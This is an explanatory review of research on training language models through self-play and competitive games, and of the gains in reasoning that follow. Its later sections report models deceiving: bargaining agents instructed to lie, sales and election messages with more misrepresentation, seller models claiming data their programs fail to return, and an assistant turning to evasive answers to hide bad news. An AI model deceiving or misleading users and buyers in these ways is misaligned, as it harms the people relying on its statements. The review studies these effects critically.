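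The instruction to deceive produced the best result. It raised the share of negotiations with a deceptive message from 21% to 83%, and the win rate from 22.2% to 32.7%. That win rate amounts to only about three more wins in 162 games than either of the two other successful instructions produced, so the experiment does not show that lying works better than hard bargaining. If all four agents followed the instruction, each would still win a quarter of the games on average. The increase shows that these models relied too readily on other agents' messages and that one agent could exploit them. Opponents that expected deception, or remembered it from earlier games, might reduce the advantage. O'Neill and colleagues did not test the deceptive agents against people.

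## Language models trained by playing zero-sum games

The language models in *Cooperate to Compete* played with the skills they already had. Other researchers train language models on games, usually hoping that learning to plan ahead or weigh probabilities will also make the models better at mathematics and science.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GAMESMITH*, give three reasons for training language models on two-player zero-sum games. The game program determines who won, so nobody has to mark the model's answers. Play can supply unlimited training data. And because one model plays both sides, its opponent improves along with it, as in the curriculum argument Bansal and colleagues made for wrestling robots. The usual alternative is to train a model on problems with known answers, which people have to write or collect.

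### One model in both seats

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on text versions of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Simple Negotiation, in which two players trade resources. Training works as follows:

1. The program picks one of the games and describes the position in words.
2. The model, told which seat it occupies, writes out its reasoning and then a move. The same model then replies from the other seat, and so on until the game ends.
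3. The winner's return R is 1 and the loser's is −1. A draw gives both 0.
4. For each game and seat, the program keeps a running average of past returns, the baseline *b*, and updates it: b ← 0.95b + 0.05R.
5. It computes each seat's advantage, A = R − b.
6. It makes everything the model wrote from that seat, including the reasoning, more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative, in proportion to the size of A.

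Suppose the first player wins 70% of games and loses the rest. The baselines settle near 0.4 for the first seat and −0.4 for the second, so a win counts as 0.6 from the first seat and 1.4 from the second, where winning is harder. A single baseline for both seats would stay near zero because the two players' returns always sum to zero, so it could not correct for the advantage of moving first. Baselines make the updates less noisy without changing their average direction.

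Without the separate baselines to reduce the noise, the model stopped writing out its reasoning within about 200 training steps and gave bare answers such as "bet". Its score on mathematics tests fell from 35% to 12%.

### How much carried over from games to mathematics

Liu and colleagues tested the trained models on six mathematics benchmarks and two others that cover science and general knowledge. For comparison, they trained the same models to imitate 25,000 winning games by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The table gives average scores in per cent:

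| Model | Before training | Imitation of winning games | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The first three are base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, and they gained 8 to 10.5 points. The other two had already been trained to follow instructions and gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. Part of the larger gains may therefore come from learning to answer in a usable form. The game results also suggest this. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the base model won 18.7% of games on average, the model trained on all three games won 59.5%, and an ordinary instruction-tuned model won 57.6%. In one dice game, the base model won 0.2% of the time and the other two won at least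 97%.

Training on three games was also little better than training on one. Qwen3-4B-Base's average rose to 43.4 with Kuhn poker alone, most of the way to the 44.5 it reached with all three games.

A rise in mathematics scores can also have little to do with what the reward measures. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) notes that some models improve at mathematics even with spurious rewards, because training brings out reasoning habits they already had. Liu and colleagues give some evidence against this explanation, since training collapsed when their model played against an opponent that moved at random.

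They also tried the language models Mistral-Small-3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite as fixed opponents. The learner improved at first but levelled off, with smaller benchmark gains than self-play produced. Its win rate against the Gemini model rose from 0% to 62.5%, while the self-play model kept winning about 51% of games against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier. The benchmark scores are better evidence for self-play than these win rates, which Liu and colleagues read as a sign that the learner with a fixed opponent was merely exploiting it. Real improvement would also raise a win rate against a fixed opponent, and a model that had stopped learning would also win about half its games against its recent self.

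In *STRATAGEM*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue that a win-or-lose reward cannot distinguish general reasoning from rules of thumb such as "King beats Queen", since either can win a game. They had GPT-4 rate how abstract the model's reasoning was, and gave more weight to games with higher ratings. On AMC-23, a mathematics test, their model scored 60%, compared with 50% for the base model and 45% for their own run of SPIRAL. Liu and colleagues had reported that SPIRAL raised the score from 42.4% to 61.6%. The test has only 40 problems, so SPIRAL's drop from the base model's score in the new run was only two problems, but the result suggests that its gains vary between runs or test set-ups.

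### Games written by a language model

SPIRAL's three small games offer limited variety, so GameSmith has language models write more. One model describes a new game and another writes the code for its rules. The second model cannot change the fixed code that assigns rewards and hides private information. A third model then implements the same description independently. If the two versions ever give different outcomes from the same random start, GameSmith rejects the game. This process added 26 games to the original three, and changes to the rules, board size and notation brought the total to 336 variants.

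Training has two stages. In the first, called distillation, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, plays the games against itself, and the smaller model learns to imitate its reasoning and moves. In the second, the smaller model plays against itself. There are hundreds of game variants, so each comes up too rarely for a running average of its returns to stay current. GameSmith's baseline therefore combines the average result of other recent plays of the same game from the same seat with a prediction based on the game's rules and size.

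Li and colleagues compared several kinds of training for Qwen3-4B-Base. All the distillation runs in the table used the same amount of text, apart from the one without reasoning:

| Training | Average on 13 reasoning benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| Distillation, synthetic games with the reasoning removed | 28.8 |
| Distillation, SPIRAL's three games | 60.6 |
| Distillation, problems that are not games | 60.8 |
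| Distillation, synthetic games | 62.5 |
| Synthetic games, then self-play with SPIRAL's baseline | 62.7 |
| Synthetic games, then self-play with GameSmith's baseline | 64.9 |

The full method gained 19.4 points, and 17.0 of them came from distillation, in which the smaller model has no opponent. Imitating the larger model's solutions to ordinary problems gained 15.3 points, so most of the improvement did not require games. Imitating moves without the reasoning made the smaller model much worse, which suggests that the larger model's written reasoning was what helped.

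The smaller model competed only in the last stage, which added 2.4 points, about an eighth of the total. With SPIRAL's baseline, that stage added 0.2 points. Competition may not account for all of the 2.4 points, because the self-play comparisons do not include a model that received the same amount of extra reinforcement learning on problems without an opponent.

The results for three other models were broadly similar. Self-play with GameSmith's baseline added 2.8 points for Qwen3-8B-Base, 0.9 for Mistral-Nemo and 0.3 for GLM-4-9B. Mistral-Nemo scored higher after distillation from ordinary problems (53.7) than after distillation from synthetic games (47.9).

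The synthetic games have the advantage of needing no human answers. On Qwen3-4B-Base, they also raised mathematics scores more than the ordinary problems did (to 45.7 rather than 40.6), perhaps because many of the games involve arithmetic. Using more families of games helped too. With the number of recorded games held constant, the average score rose from 59.1 with four families to 63.5 with 23.

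### Training with and without an opponent

Kim (2026), in *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?*, tested the effect of an opponent more directly. In both versions of the experiment, a model learned to write legal arguments, with rewards for correct citations and for covering the required legal points. One version added an opponent, a copy of the model that attacked each argument, and gave the writer a further reward if the argument survived.

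A separate model then compared arguments from the two versions without knowing which was which. The version trained with an opponent won 28 comparisons, lost 29 and tied 9. Kim repeated the test with a stronger opponent and got 32 wins, 32 losses and 2 ties. An earlier test had shown a 29% advantage for competitive training on 18 cases, but this became a slight disadvantage when Kim added 11 more.

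The samples are too small to rule out a moderate benefit, since a true win rate of 60% would be compatible with either comparison. Kim also found a flaw in the survival reward. It depended on whether the two sides cited the authorities in a model answer, but a good opposing lawyer cites different ones, so the attacks barely affected the reward. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against competition in general, though it shows that adding an opponent does not guarantee a benefit.

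An opponent can also provide a curriculum when its interests are only partly opposed to the learner's. In *The Chase Is the Curriculum, the Capture Anchors the Credit*, Yu, Chen and Tan (2026) trained one model to choose the difficulty of puzzles and another to solve them. If the solver succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts, the first model receives the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, minus a penalty for repeating itself, so its reward is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. In a zero-sum version, the first model would do best by setting puzzles the solver could never solve, and the solver would learn nothing from them. With this reward, replacing a puzzle that is too hard with an easier one can benefit both models.

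With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this method raised success on questions about a fictional world from 25.0% to 65.8%, compared with 43.3% for standard reinforcement learning. The score on an instruction-following test fell from 63.0% to 61.2%. The results support adjusting difficulty to the learner, which self-play also does, but they do not show that the learner needs a rival.

### Adding a cooperative game

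Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) included a game with a shared reward in *MARSHAL*. They trained Qwen3-4B by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Mini Hanabi, a smaller version of the cooperative card game in which both players receive 1 for each card they play correctly. They trained three models on one game each and a fourth on all three.

The researchers then used these models in two systems in which several copies of a model work on the same question. In MAD, copies argue for different answers in a debate. In AutoGen, they cooperate. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics and knowledge benchmarks, with a single copy for comparison:

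| Training | Single model | Debate (MAD) | Cooperation (AutoGen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No game training | 60.74 | 72.45 | 79.14 |
| SPIRAL | 63.75 | 73.41 | 80.05 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 63.54 | 75.01 | 80.15 |
| Kuhn poker | 61.38 | 74.54 | 81.54 |
| Mini Hanabi | 62.05 | 73.70 | 81.54 |
| All three games | 62.79 | 75.96 | 82.15 |

Yuan and colleagues have only weak evidence for their conclusion that competitive games produce skills for debate and cooperative games produce skills for collaboration. In AutoGen, the poker model and the Hanabi model scored the same. In the debate, the poker model was ahead by only 0.84 points on average across seven tests. One of those tests has 30 problems, so one more correct answer there would raise the average by almost half a point. The model trained on all three games did best in both systems, but its training had more variety as well as both kinds of reward,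 so either could explain the result.

Training against fixed expert opponents made the models less flexible. A model trained this way on tic-tac-toe scored 88 when it moved first, compared with 75 for the self-play model. But in Connect Four, which neither model had practised, it scored 20 and the self-play model scored 31. The model trained against a fixed poker opponent scored zero in every other game, including another form of poker. It may have stopped producing legal moves.

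### Teams with hidden roles

Two-player games have no teammates. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, November 2026) uses games between two teams whose members talk openly but may hide which side they are on. In Werewolves, for example, two werewolves know each other and try to survive among four villagers, who discuss their suspicions and vote each day on whom to execute. The only reward for playing well comes from the team winning.

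Qwen3-4B first learned to imitate turns from games that stronger models had won. The researchers then continued with reinforcement learning on three games in three ways:

- **Single seat:** the learner plays one team member, frozen copies of the imitation-trained model play the others, and a stronger model, Gemma-3-27B, plays the opposing team.
- **Whole team:** the learner plays every member of one team against Gemma.
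- **Self-play:** the learner plays both teams.

In the tests, the trained model always controlled a whole team against Gemma. The table gives the percentage of games won:

| Training | Three games used in training | Three new games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3 | 38.6 |
| Imitation only | 56.7 | 39.7 |
| Single seat, 180 steps | 81.1 | 54.4 |
| Whole team, best reported results | 80.3 | 46.9 |
| Self-play, 40 steps | 68.6 | 42.8 |

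Self-play at first improved as quickly as the other methods, but it broke down near step 90, when the model began writing until it reached the length limit. The same thing happened after a restart. All twelve single-seat runs finished without a breakdown, so there is fairly strong evidence that single-seat training is more stable than self-play.

Its advantage over whole-team training is less certain. The 54.4% comes from a single run, measured when it did best on the new games. A second run reached 51.4% after 60 steps but fell to 38.1% by step 180. Ten runs with a lighter version of the method averaged 45.8%, slightly below whole-team training. After 240 steps, the run that had reached 54.4% won only 44.7% of the new games, although it won more of the games it had trained on (85.6%).

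Although these results seem to conflict with SPIRAL and MARSHAL, where fixed opponents led to narrow skills, some of what the model learned here also worked only against its training opponent. The researchers tested it against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had never played. On the majority side, which has to share information and find the hidden players, training raised its win rate from 40.8% to 57.2%. On the hidden side, which has to deceive, its win rate stayed at 37.5%, although it had risen from 51.9% to 74.4% against Gemma. The model's cooperative skills therefore carried over to a new opponent better than its deceptive skills.

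### Competing for buyers and votes

Training a model to win can also change how honest it is. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the more popular message. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the simulated people's comments.

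GPT-4o checked the new messages against the source material. The table gives the percentage with each problem:

| Problem | Model | Before training | Trained on winning messages | Trained on comments too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| Misrepresentation in sales | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
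| Disinformation in elections | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| Disinformation on social media | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

Most rates rose even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The relative increases sound larger than the absolute ones: a reported 188.6% rise in disinformation means that it went from 1.66% to 4.79% of Qwen's posts. Llama's posts became more accurate.

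The paper's summary also combines results from different training runs. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Llama trained only on winning messages gained 6.3% in sales, but its deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%. The version that also learned from comments had the 14.0% rise, and its sales gain was 5.9%. For elections, the summary pairs a gain by Llama with increases in disinformation and populism by Qwen.

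El and Zou attribute the changes to competition, but the two competing messages in training came from the same model. The model learned to write what the simulated readers preferred, and a seller without rivals could also learn to exaggerate if exaggeration persuaded more people to buy. Rewarding a model for individual messages, with no second message to beat, would help separate the effect of rivalry from the effect of seeking approval. Training on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the change came from further training alone.

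Other evidence suggests that the objective matters. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) reviews experiments with language models in markets and finds that the models tend to behave worse once honesty and payoff diverge. It also covers models that tell users what they want to hear, a behavior that doesn't require a competitor.

In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied a market with actual rivals. Ten programs that collect data from Amazon competed for 360 questions, and ten others did the same for Instagram. The buyers were AI agents that read the programs' descriptions and picked one program per question. A language model wrote each description, and its only instruction was to get the program selected more often. It could see its own program's output, the other descriptions and how often buyers had chosen each program. The researchers had already run every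 program, so they knew which ones could answer.

All five seller models added claims over time, including claims about data that their programs usually failed to return. Gemini 3.8 Flash's final Amazon descriptions contained an average of 4.7 claims that contradicted evidence it had seen, while the other four models averaged at most 0.8 on either platform. Buyers continued to do well with those four sellers. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, buyers' success rate fell from 89% to about 30% on Amazon, where choosing at random would give 28%, and from 77% to 40% on Instagram.

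Each question went to exactly one seller, so whenever one seller was selected, the others lost out. The buyers' failures did not affect any seller's objective. Competition visibly affected the Gemini sellers, which copied the wording of the most successful descriptions until buyers could no longer tell the programs apart. However, every seller had rivals and the same instruction, so comparing the models cannot show how much competition or the instruction contributed. It does show that different models can behave very differently under the same incentives.

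Dishonesty does not always help a model win. In the bidding contests of *Evolving Deception* (2026), models usually deceived even without permission. Explicit permission raised the density of deception in GPT-5's bids from 0.64 to 0.78 but did not improve its win rate.

The reward can also change the form that dishonesty takes. In He and colleagues' social games, reinforcement learning led hidden players to make fewer statements they knew to be false, but to accuse players they knew to be innocent more often. The other players could check a false statement against the game's record, but could not disprove an accusation as easily. A similar change appeared in a separate test that gave an AI assistant a reason to hide bad news. Outright lies fell from 47% of conversations after imitation to 31% after 240 steps of reinforcement learning, while evasive or incomplete answers rose from 27% to 45%.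 The share of truthful answers did not change significantly.
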